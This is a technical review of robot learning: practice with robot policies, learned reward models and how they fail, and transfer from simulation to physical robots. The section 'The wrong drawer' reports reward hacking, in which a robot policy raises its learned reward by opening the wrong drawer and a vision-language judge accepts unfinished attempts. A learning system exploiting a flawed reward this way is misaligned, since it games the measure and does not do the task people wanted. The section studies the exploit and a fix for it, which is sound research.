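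### The closest successor to the banana test

ReWiND comes nearest to practising something new. Its reward model estimates the share of a task completed, from a video and an instruction. Its training data combine a few demonstrations from the robot's own table with a large open collection of other robot recordings. The robot, a pair of inexpensive Koch arms, practised five tasks for an hour each:

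- separating two cups, a demonstrated task
- folding a towel, also demonstrated but harder
- opening a bin among a great deal of visual clutter
- putting an orange cup on a red plate, which required a new sequence of actions
- putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box, where the wording was new

Average success across the five tasks rose from 12 to 68 per cent, compared with a rise from 8 to 10 per cent with a competing reward model. Zhang and colleagues thus extended the banana result to several objects and more than one kind of novelty, starting from a much lower success rate. But the average includes the two demonstrated tasks, and the three unseen ones are variations on a small set of tabletop skills.

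A person also told the robot when it had succeeded. The researchers considered declaring success when predicted progress passed a threshold, but the range of predictions varied too much between unseen tasks. The steps-to-go threshold had worked for the banana, where the board, the camera and the type of goal were all familiar.

### Putting the scene back

Block pushing needs few resets because almost any arrangement of blocks is a valid start for another instruction, but a folded shirt has to be unfolded and a plugged-in cable unplugged before the next attempt. For the Ethernet task, a two-hour session gave Physical Intelligence only 15 minutes of robot data, and resets and other overhead took up the rest. *ALOE* (2026) also trains vision-language-action models on physical robots, but it still relies on human supervision during attempts and names automated resets as the next step.

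Building a robot that can restore any scene is not an easy way out. Fang and colleagues point out that such a robot would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn. They chose eight tasks in four reversible pairs instead, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. Before each attempt, a vision-language model looks at the table and works out which tasks are possible. The system then picks among them with probability

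P(task i) = w_i / Σ w_j, where w_i = max(ε, 1 − recent success rate of task i)

The sum runs over the possible tasks, and ε is a small minimum that ensures the robot still sometimes picks tasks it has mastered. If the robot has recently succeeded in 90, 60 and 30 per cent of its attempts at the three possible tasks, it picks them with probabilities of about 8, 33 and 58 per cent.

The same vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges whether the task succeeded by comparing pictures taken before and after the attempt. Its judgements matched people's on all 100 test pairs. As in the Ethernet work, a small network learns corrections to a frozen policy, here π0.5. The robot applies a correction only when a second network predicts that it will help. Over five runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent.

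In one six-hour run, a person had to step in 30 times, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 of the 30 cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. Such positions were rare in the demonstrations, so the policy had few ways of recovering from them.

Even a small mismatch in starting positions can stop practice. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a low-cost arm move a cube into a tray and back again, using two policies that each reset the task for the other. At first, the policy for placing the cube failed all five attempts in this loop. Each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, while every demonstration began from a fixed home position. Sending the arm home between attempts solved that problem, but the policy still succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts, compared with ten out of ten in separate trials.

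Their policies did not learn during the experiment, which measured only the time and effort attempts took. Under two simple scheduling rules, failed attempts took up 27 and 36 per cent of the time the arm spent on tasks. A robot with a low success rate would lose much more time and would probably leave more scenes for a person to repair. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) proposes practising inside a learned simulator, which would avoid physical resets.

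### Why practice needs something to build on

Reinforcement learning can only make an action more probable after the robot has tried it. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and every attempt fails, then every return is 0 and REINFORCE changes nothing. With a success probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Twenty attempts have about a 99 per cent chance of including a success if the probability of success on each attempt is p = 0.2, but only about a 2 per cent chance if p = 0.001. A motion missing from the demonstrations can be far rarer than that. If unscrewing a lid takes ten turning movements in a row and the policy gives each a probability of one in a hundred, it will produce the full sequence about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

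*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the same threshold outside robotics, on a reasoning task. When the starting model never produced a correct solution, none of the four training methods raised its success rate above zero. On a version of the task where it succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, the model learned with all four. Two of the methods also scored intermediate steps, but they based each score on how often the model went on to succeed from that step, so without any successes these scores were zero too.

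A reward model trained on other tasks can help when a robot rarely succeeds, because it can also score failed attempts. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested ReWiND on eight unseen tasks where the starting policy almost never succeeded. The policy's success rate stayed near zero when it practised with only a success bonus, but typically reached 79 per cent when it practised with the progress reward. The researchers had picked tasks on which the policy's first attempts looked reasonable, so it probably got close to the goal often enough for better attempts to score higher than worse ones.

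On the physical arms, starting performance strongly predicted how well a robot learned a task. Practice did not help a policy that confidently carried out the wrong task, because unlearning a habit took a long time and the training method penalised large departures from the original policy. For their own system, Fang and colleagues assume that the pretrained policy has some competence at every task, so that practice refines behaviour it already has.

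A pretrained model can supply some of the missing competence by guiding the learner early in training. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), a vision-language-action model occasionally suggests a direction of movement to a policy learning from sparse rewards, and stops once the rewards improve. This sped up learning on every task, including pushing a cube, which the guiding model had not been trained on. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the policy's weights fixed, adds past attempts and their rewards to the policy's input, and reports higher success, including on unseen tasks.

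The newest general policies may be good enough to start practising from. According to Physical Intelligence, π0.7 matches fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of dexterous tasks and can perform tasks missing from its training data. But π\*0.6 and the π0.5 system practised tasks that had their own demonstrations, while ReWiND practised unseen tasks with a small policy trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues expect a stronger policy to help, but warn that fine-tuning a large one during practice takes a lot of computation and robot time. Freezing the large policy and training a small correction avoids most of both. However, a correction that stays close to the frozen policy's movements is unlikely to produce a motion the policy would never attempt.

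## General reward models and how they fail on unfamiliar tasks

The steps-to-go model could score progress with a banana that was not in its robot data, but the board and the camera were the same as in training. A robot on another bench with other tasks would need a newly trained model. Since 2023, several groups have tried to build one reward model that can score any task on any robot from a video and an instruction.

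Language models can also write a reward as code, as the 2023 system Eureka did for simulated tasks. Such code typically relies on exact quantities from the simulator, such as how far a drawer is open. Zhang and colleagues note that these quantities are difficult to obtain on a physical robot.

### Asking whether the robot succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) judged whether an agent had completed a task by asking a model about a video of the attempt. They showed eight frames to Flamingo, a vision-language model (VLM) with three billion parameters, and asked it a yes-or-no question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Without further training, its accuracy was close to chance, so they fine-tuned it on recordings that people had labelled, including more than 540,000 from a simulated playroom.

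The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes the detector accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The detector scored 83.4 per cent on new recordings of familiar playroom tasks. It scored 59.3 per cent on tasks missing from its training, such as arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles. A detector built specially for the playroom scored 49.9 per cent on those tasks, so pretraining helped a little.

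The fine-tuned VLM helped more when only the image changed. On six physical tasks with gears, switching from the front camera to the back one lowered its score by at most 7.8 points, while the purpose-built detectors' scores fell by 11.5 to 48.3 points.

### Estimating progress from shuffled frames

A yes-or-no answer gives no credit for getting halfway. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no robot training, what percentage of the task was complete at each frame of a video. When the frames were in order, the model tended to output steadily rising numbers whatever the robot had done. They therefore shuffled them:

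1. They take 30 frames from the video and show the first one separately as the starting point. Without it, a drawer opening and a drawer closing would be impossible to tell apart.
2. They shuffle the frames and give them to the model with the instruction.
3. The model outputs a percentage for each frame in turn, with its earlier estimates still in view.
4. A program puts the estimates back in the original order.

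To give a frame a high number, the model now has to recognise from the image that the drawer is nearly open.

Ma and colleagues scored the method by *value-order correlation*, the rank correlation between its estimates and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are opposite. If four consecutive frames get 10, 40, 30 and 90 per cent, the middle two are swapped and the correlation is 0.8. The method averaged 0.74 on RT-1's demonstrations but −0.01 on DROID, where the arm often hides the objects or the camera has a poor view. On 250 harder two-armed tasks the median was 0.12, and adding one solved example to the prompt raised it to 0.37. The method doesn't suit stirring and wiping, because their frames have no unique order.

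Failed attempts tend to contain repeated and backtracking movements, which are hard to put in order, so a low correlation can also indicate failure. In simulated tests, 71 per cent of the attempts accepted this way were real successes. When the researchers asked a yes-or-no question instead, only 33 per cent of the accepted attempts were real successes, and policies trained on them often got worse.

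### Training on failures

More recent reward models learn specifically to score robot videos. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so developers create artificial ones from videos of successes. ReWiND plays a recording forwards and then backwards. If a 100-frame video of a robot lifting a cup runs to frame 60 and then back to frame 45, the robot appears to drop the cup, and the target for the model's output rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.45. Removing the reversed footage from training lowered the rank correlation between ReWiND's scores and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.56 on unseen simulated tasks.

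Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VLAC on pairs of images. For frame i and a frame Δt steps later in a video of T frames, the label is

c = Δt / (T − i)

In a 100-frame video, the progress label for going from frame 20 to frame 60 is 40/80, or half of the remaining work. Swapping the two images gives an example of lost progress. Because the labels require no robot commands, VLAC's training data can include about 3,000 hours of people doing things with their hands.

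Another way to create a failure example is to keep a successful video and change the instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) might pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot, and give it the lowest score. They also cut successful videos short. When they left out both kinds of artificial failure, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale.

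Real failures are harder to use, because nobody knows what percentage of a failed task was complete at each moment. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore also train on comparisons. They show the model two videos with the same instruction and have it predict which does the task better, so a failed attempt only has to be labelled as worse than a given success. The comparison loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and they add it to separate losses for progress and success. Their dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 robot bodies.

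| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Video so far, instruction | Share of the task completed |
| VLAC | Two images, instruction | Progress gained or lost between them; whether the task is done |
| RoboReward | Whole video, instruction | Score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete) |
| Robometer | One or two videos, instruction | Progress and probability of success at each frame; which video is better |

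### Scores on unseen tasks and robots

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose task descriptions did not occur in RoboReward's training data. People checked every score. The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. The general-purpose models are now dated. RoboReward's error also varied a lot between sets of tasks, and was 1.39 on one set of two-armed tasks. Although the task descriptions were new, the recordings came from the same collections as the training data, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar robots.

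Liang and colleagues collected 976 new recordings at three institutions. The recordings cover six bodies, including human hands, and three of the six were missing from Robometer's data. They measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean 82 per cent of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47, the shuffled-frame method 0.19 with GPT-5 mini, and VLAC 0.08. A larger version of ReWiND trained on Robometer's data scored 0.01. This version does not start from a pretrained VLM, so its failure fits the earlier finding that joint pretraining on images and text improves a reward model.

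Value-order correlation is a poor guide to this ability. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress had a correlation of 0.93 on successful videos but a τ of 0.31. Adding comparisons and failure data to the training raised τ to 0.64, but the correlation only to 0.94. A model that outputs rising numbers for every video would have a high correlation, but its numbers would also rise on failed attempts, which are most of what a robot produces when it is new to a task.

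Rewording the instruction can also change a reward model's score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping the video fixed and rewording the instruction without changing its meaning. When the rewrites described the finished state instead of the action, or the reverse, some general-purpose VLMs gave the same video both a failing and a passing score in more than half of cases. The two RoboReward models did so in 9 and 11 per cent of cases, but they had an advantage because the benchmark takes its videos from the RoboReward test set, which resembles their training data. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent.

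### From better scores to better policies

In simulation, Lee and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on three tasks with reward models saved at different stages of training. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success was 0.83. On physical robots, the reward model with the better benchmark result also produced the better policy in all four published comparisons.

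| Task | Before practice | Lower-scoring reward model | Higher-scoring reward model | Person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: move a toy monkey | 5% | 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 50% (RoboReward) | 75% |
| Lee and colleagues: open a drawer | 10% | 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 80% (RoboReward) | 90% |
| Liang and colleagues: one-stage task | 20% | 55% (RoboReward) | 85% (Robometer) | – |
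| Liang and colleagues: two-stage task | 20% | 20% (RoboReward) | 70% (Robometer) | – |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the smaller gaps are uncertain, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing. Robometer's one-stage result took at most 45 minutes of practice, with a person needed only to reset the scene. In all four cases, the practice method learned which random noise to start the original policy from, without changing the policy's weights. The robot could therefore choose better movements from those the policy could already produce, but could not learn new ones.

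Zhai and colleagues report that success rates on four physical tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 episodes of practice with VLAC. They had first trained the policy on nearly 100 remote-controlled demonstrations. If the robot went too long without a success, the policy deteriorated quickly and almost never recovered.

A more accurate detector does not always lead to a much better policy. For inserting a large gear, Du and colleagues' purpose-built detector had 99.1 per cent balanced accuracy and the fine-tuned VLM had 95.0 per cent. Policies cloned from the demonstrations they accepted succeeded in 33 and 30 per cent of 100 trials, respectively.

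### False positives when success is rare

Suppose a detector accepts 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures. A robot that succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts gives it 10 successes, of which it accepts 9, and 90 failures, of which it also accepts 9. Half of the accepted attempts are failures. If the robot succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, the detector accepts 54 successes and 4 failures, so about 93 per cent of the accepted attempts are real. In general,

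share of accepted attempts that are real = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the robot's success rate, a the share of successes accepted and b the share of failures accepted. At a success rate of 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of accepted attempts would be real. A robot starts a new task with a low p, which is where the detector is least useful, and a and b are probably worse there too, because the detector is also facing an unfamiliar task.

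Better detectors reduce the problem but do not remove it. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2 per cent balanced accuracy for an open model that judges an attempt from ten frames and costs about $0.19 per thousand verdicts. The 268 test episodes all came from a familiar type of robot. If the model misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, and the robot succeeded one time in ten, about 31 per cent of the attempts the model accepted would be failures. For nine in ten accepted attempts to be successes at that success rate, a detector that catches 90 per cent of successes could accept only about 1 per cent of failures.

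The harm from a success detector's errors depends on how the robot uses its outputs. If the robot clones every accepted attempt, it copies the wrongly accepted failures along with the successes. Reinforcement learning can tolerate more errors. If each accepted attempt earns a reward of 1, the average reward is b + (a − b)p, where p is the true success rate and a and b are the fractions of successes and failures that the detector accepts. This average rises with p as long as a is greater than b and the detector is equally likely to accept any kind of failure, so the errors slow learning but don't change which policy is best. If the detector mostly accepts one kind of failure, however, the policy can increase its reward by failing in that way more often.

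### The wrong drawer

In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy learned only from a VLM's yes-or-no rewards. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task because the VLM kept labelling unfinished attempts as successful. The paper's remedy is to use demonstrations to optimise the VLM's prompt.

A developer who measures true success would notice that, but could miss the exploit in the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, where success rose too. Their robot had to open the middle of three drawers while the top one was slightly open. They trained the same policy in simulation with either Robometer's reward or the simulator's exact measure of task completion, then ran the trained policies on a physical arm without further training.

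| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Testing accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But most of the failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. RoboReward's reward had much the same effect on the policy.

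The reason lies in how reinforcement learning redistributes probability. When training penalises departures from the original policy, the best solution has a known form:

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty. In the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt is given its group's average score and β is 0.5, the probabilities of successes, wrong-drawer failures and remaining failures are multiplied by about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4 respectively, then rescaled to add up to 1. Successes rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while the remaining failures become less common. Wrong-drawer failures increase because they score above the average attempt,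 even though they score below successes.

Liang and colleagues had already seen a related fault in RoboReward, which often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. This ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. They trained Robometer on mismatched videos and instructions partly so that it would reward only the right task, but two drawers are harder to tell apart than two different tasks. In one set of drawer attempts by Luo and colleagues, Robometer's success test accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 per cent of real successes.

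### Predicting and removing the exploit

The explanation depends only on what the starting policy does, so Luo and colleagues could turn it into a test to run before training. They record the policy's attempts, label those in which it acts on the wrong object, and compare the average score of these attempts with that of the attempts they would replace. If the wrong-object attempts score higher, training should make the error more common. The prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it beforehand. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the test predicted that the error would increase, and stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In two other arrangements it predicted no increase, and such stacks disappeared. The test requires between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

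Several obvious fixes failed. Gentler training only slowed the growth of the error. Subtracting the score that the same attempt would get if the instruction named the wrong drawer did not help, because Robometer detected that a drawer was opening but did not identify which one the instruction meant. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved also penalised good attempts, because the robot often nudges neighbouring drawers.

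The successful method alters the video that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the program moves every object that the instruction does not name back to where it started and renders the video again. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. With this reward, simulated success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true completion signal. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent with no wrong stacks.

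The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back and redraw the scene, so it can't be applied directly to a robot practicing in the real world. A classifier trained on labelled outcomes also raised success without increasing the error, but a general reward model is supposed to make collecting such labels unnecessary. Luo and colleagues recommend training future reward models on harder failures, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

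## Training in simulation and running on a real robot

Training in simulation avoids physical resets and wear on equipment. Ye, Fu and colleagues note in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) that simulation also supplies labels for the state of the scene, such as which drawer is open, at negligible cost per extra episode. But a policy trained only in simulation has no experience of real friction and contact, whereas the Generalist AI model that followed a simulated demonstration did.

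Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities. The *reality gap* is the difference between the two environments, in how things move and in what the sensors record. The *performance gap* is the difference in one policy's results:

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here J is the expected return of policy π, or its success rate. A gripper that closes until its fingers stop may work as well on the real robot as in a simulator whose friction is wrong by a third, so the performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. A small reality gap can also lead to a large performance gap, because reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that works in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors.

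### Where the simulator and the robot disagree

The reality gap has many separate causes. The table shows how the main ones might affect a robot picking up a mug.

| Cause | Usual assumption in simulation | On the robot | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | A perfect camera and clean textures | Glare, distortion, missing depth readings at edges | The robot misjudges where the handle is |
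| Contact and friction | Contact at a few points, simple friction | Surfaces give way, and friction changes with sliding speed | The mug slips |
| Deformation | Rigid objects and rigid robot links | Soft objects squash and long arms bend | The grip closes in the wrong place |
| Actuators | Motors deliver the requested torque at once | Lag, play in the gears, hidden filters | The hand overshoots |
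| Delay | Messages arrive instantly | Images and commands arrive late or get lost | The robot reacts to an old view |
| Calibration | Exact camera position and arm dimensions | Small errors in both | The hand reaches beside the mug |

Even small values of some of these errors can matter. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 mm during a 50-millisecond delay. A camera aimed one degree off its assumed direction misplaces an object 60 cm away by about 10 mm, which is far too much for a plug that has to fit with 3 mm to spare.

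Motor control is harder to get right than it looks, because manufacturers rarely disclose how their controllers work. *Into My Arms* (2026) trains a robot called AIREC to move people from a bed to a wheelchair. Its simulator computes each joint's torque from a standard rule:

τ = K_p (θ_cmd − θ) − K_d θ̇

The first term pulls the joint from its current angle θ towards the commanded angle θ_cmd, and the second slows it in proportion to its speed θ̇. With K_p = 100, K_d = 5, an error of 0.1 radians and a speed of 0.4 radians per second, the torque is 10 − 2 = 8 newton-metres. The physical robot uses several nested controllers, and the researchers did not know their exact equation. Its torques differed substantially from the simulated ones.

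Simulators built for rigid bodies handle deformation poorly, but even a crude approximation can be good enough for policies to work on a real robot. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) models a flexible, tendon-driven arm in a rigid-body simulator. Its policies succeeded in 73 per cent of simulated episodes on both a grasping task and a switch task. On the physical arm, they succeeded in 16 of 21 grasping attempts (76 per cent) and 18 of 23 switch attempts (78 per cent). The small improvement could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a large loss.

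### How disagreements add up over a task

A simple bound relates errors at each step to the final success rate. Imagine running the same policy in the simulator and on the robot from the same starting state. Suppose that, whenever the two runs have matched so far, their random outcomes can be paired so that the next step matches too with probability at least 1 − ε. The runs then match all the way through a task of T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. Matching runs either both succeed or both fail, so the two success rates differ by at most

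1 − (1 − ε)^T

With one mismatch in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001), the success rate can fall by at most 26 percentage points on a task of 300 steps and 78 points on one of 1,500. At ten commands per second, those tasks last 30 seconds and two and a half minutes. A policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in simulation could fall to 64 per cent on the shorter task and 12 per cent on the longer one.

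This worst case assumes that any mismatch is enough to turn a success into a failure. A robot that uses feedback can do much better. If a mug slides 5 mm further than it did in simulation, the next image shows its new position and the hand can follow. If the robot fully corrects 19 out of 20 mismatches, only one step in 20,000 has a mismatch that isn't fully corrected, and the limits fall to about 1.5 and 7 points.

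The bound is no use for comparing two deterministic simulators that differ slightly. If one moves a block 10.0 mm per step and the other 10.1 mm, they never match exactly, so ε is 1 and the bound is 100 points, even if every episode ends the same way in both.

For small continuous errors, it matters more whether they shrink or grow. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most δ and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After T steps the total is at most

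δ (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

With δ = 0.1 mm and 300 steps, the error stays below 1 mm if L is 0.9 and can reach 30 mm if L is 1. If L is 1.02, the formula gives almost two metres, which makes the simulator's predictions useless. Feedback lowers L by steering the hand back towards its target. Contact can raise L sharply, since a peg may slide into its hole from one position but catch on the rim from another a millimetre away.

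### Measuring and fitting the simulator

The most direct remedy is *system identification*, which means adjusting the simulator's parameters until it reproduces measurements from the robot. Engineers record the robot carrying out a series of commands, replay those commands in the simulator and calculate the average squared difference between the states:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_t(sim) − s_t(real)‖²

They then look for the parameters that minimize E. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, Hong and Zhang (2026) moved a physical robot and its simulated copy in the same direction for the same length of time. They adjusted the control settings and force limit of each joint motor until the movements matched, and did this for every type of hand they used.

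This assumes that the simulator has the right equations and only the numbers are wrong, and that measurements can determine those numbers. A block sliding to rest on a level table slows down at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. Its mass cancels out, so you can calculate the friction from a recording of the slide, but not the weight a robot would have to lift. The right values also change over time, as batteries run down, motors heat up and gears wear.

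When the equations themselves are wrong, a neural network can learn what they leave out:

next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction

Aljalbout and colleagues review corrections of this kind for friction in joints, air resistance on racing drones and the bending of a pneumatic arm. A *learned actuator model* applies the idea to motors, using recent commands and joint movements to predict the torque the motor will produce, including its lag. Such a model is reliable only for movements like those in its recordings. If engineers recorded only slow movements and the policy begins making fast ones during training, the model has to extrapolate, and the policy may learn to exploit its errors, much as a robot can exploit a learned reward.

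### Randomising what is hard to measure

*Domain randomisation* gives up on finding the one correct simulator. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, lighting and delay, and training looks for the policy with the best average result:

maximise over π: E over μ ~ p(μ) of J(π, μ)

Here μ is the set of properties drawn for an episode, and p is the distribution they come from. Hong and Zhang, for example, varied friction, object size and object weight, and added noise to the observations.

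A 2017 paper by Josh Tobin and colleagues described domain randomization, which varies the simulation's settings during training. Researchers also used the technique early on for drone navigation, and in 2019 OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. OpenAI's program automatically widened the ranges of the simulated physics settings as the policy succeeded, so engineers did not have to guess how much variation the policy could handle.

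The method assumes that the training distribution covers the physical robot's behavior. Varying the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2 covers a mug with a coefficient of 0.7, but if every simulated handle is rigid, it does not prepare the robot for a handle that bends. A policy with memory can also learn from the variation to identify its current conditions. In rapid motor adaptation, the policy infers a compact description of the robot's current dynamics and adjusts its actions accordingly.

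A policy that has to cope with every condition may become cautious, gripping every mug as if it were slippery. Wide variation also makes the simulated test harder than the real one. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) found that success rates were often lower in its heavily randomised simulator than on the robot, especially for the policies that transferred well. Several competing methods did well in simulation but failed to transfer reliably, so the policy with the highest simulated score may not be the best one on the robot.

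### Training on simulated and real demonstrations together

Another option is to keep some real demonstrations in the training data. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, combine the two cloning losses:

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

They set α to 0.5 and had 1,000 simulated and 50 real demonstrations per task, so each real demonstration counted 20 times as much as a simulated one. They then trained the policy further on its own attempts in a simulated copy of the workspace, where the program detected the stage at which each attempt failed. They kept the loss on real demonstrations in the objective during this training so that the policy would not forget them.

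The resulting policy succeeded in 84.4 per cent of 90 physical trials, including trials of the plug with about 3 mm of clearance. With different lighting, backgrounds and object positions, it succeeded in 72.2 per cent of trials. Under familiar conditions, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded in only three fewer trials out of 90 (3.3 percentage points). These results support combining real demonstrations with simulated practice more strongly than they support the new training rule.

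In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how useful simulated demonstrations are. They reconstructed a room from smartphone images and had people steer a simulated humanoid through each of three tasks 15 times. A program then adapted these recordings to new positions and kept the adaptations that succeeded in simulation. The researchers fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on different sets of demonstrations and tested each resulting model on a physical Unitree G1.

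| Demonstrations per task | Banana into basket | Hat onto cabinet | Fruit basket onto stool | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 8/20 | 11/20 | 9/20 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 7/20 | 10/20 | 9/20 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12/20 | 15/20 | 13/20 | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 11/20 | 12/20 | 9/20 | 53.3% |

Simulated demonstrations worked almost as well as the same number of real ones. On the banana task, the success rate was 35 per cent with simulated demonstrations and 40 per cent with real ones, a difference of one trial. Simulation's main advantage was that the researchers could generate far more data. For the banana task, the program produced 50 successful demonstrations in 0.56 hours, compared with 1.35 hours by remote control, though reconstructing the room and objects took another seven hours.

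The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra generate 100 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks, using the same recordings and full access to the simulator's state. Policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded in four of 20 banana trials and none of 20 hat trials.

Adding real demonstrations to the 800 simulated ones did not help, and may have hurt. To find out why, Yang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the banana was on the lower part of the table in the real demonstrations and on the upper part in the simulated ones.

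| Training data | Banana on upper part | Banana on lower part |
|---|---|---|
| 25 real demonstrations (lower part) | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| 25 simulated demonstrations (upper part) | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| Both sets | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Both sets, with real images in the simulated demonstrations | 5/5 | 5/5 |

For the last row, the researchers replayed the simulated movements on the physical robot and replaced the simulated images with those its camera recorded. They kept the simulated commands as the training targets. Performance improved in both areas, which suggests that the problem was the simulated images rather than the movements. The mixed policy may have learned to associate real-looking images with the lower part of the table. Every image looks real when the physical robot runs, so this association would steer it away from the upper part. With five trials per cell, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

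### Why walking transfers more easily

Walking policies trained in simulation now routinely run on physical robots. Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel with very robust four-legged walking on difficult terrain and, more recently, control of two-legged robots. Manipulation has also had successes, but they depend more on the particular task and objects.

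A walking robot deals mainly with its own body, which its manufacturer has measured, and with the ground. It can often sense what it needs from its joints and balance, without relying on realistic images. Many foot positions are acceptable, and the next step can correct a poor one. A robot handling objects has to locate things it may never have seen, whose weight and friction it doesn't know. An error of a few millimetres can make its grip fail, and it may not get a second attempt if it drops a glass.

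Zero-HLM includes both kinds of behaviour. With 100 simulated demonstrations, the robot reached the table in all 20 trials but picked up the banana in only ten. This difference alone is weak evidence about transfer, because the policy trained on real demonstrations had the same results. A separate controller, trained beforehand, also handled the details of walking and balance.

Picking things up depended much more on accurate simulated images than walking across the room did. When Yang and colleagues replaced the realistic reconstruction of the room with ordinary computer graphics, the robot still reached the table in 18 of 20 trials but picked up the banana in only three.

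Whole-body movements as complex as those in soccer can transfer from simulation to a real robot. *Physical Self-Play* (2026), from the robotics company Skild AI, describes a policy that learned soccer in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim by playing against recent versions of itself. Its only objective was to score. At first it could barely walk, but it later learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. The company ran the policy on a physical humanoid after 140 years of simulated play and published video of a match.

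The policy ran on hardware, but Skild AI gives no success rates or number of attempts, and the video could show an unusually good match. Nobody wrote rewards for dribbling or tackling, but the company proposes self-play as a stage after pretraining on human recordings, and it has not shown that those recordings contained nothing similar. Many mistakes are also easier to recover from in soccer than in fine manipulation, because a player who misses the ball can often kick again.

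### Manipulation trained only in simulation

*MolmoB0T* (2026) makes the strongest recent claim for manipulation. Its policies, trained without real demonstrations, succeeded in 79.2 per cent of physical tests with a stationary robot, more than twice the rate of the best competitor, a version of π0.5 trained on the DROID dataset. The simulated data covered only rigid objects and those with moving parts such as hinges. The paper leaves cloth and tasks dominated by contact for future work, and acknowledges that reliable deployment may still require data from the place where the robot will work.

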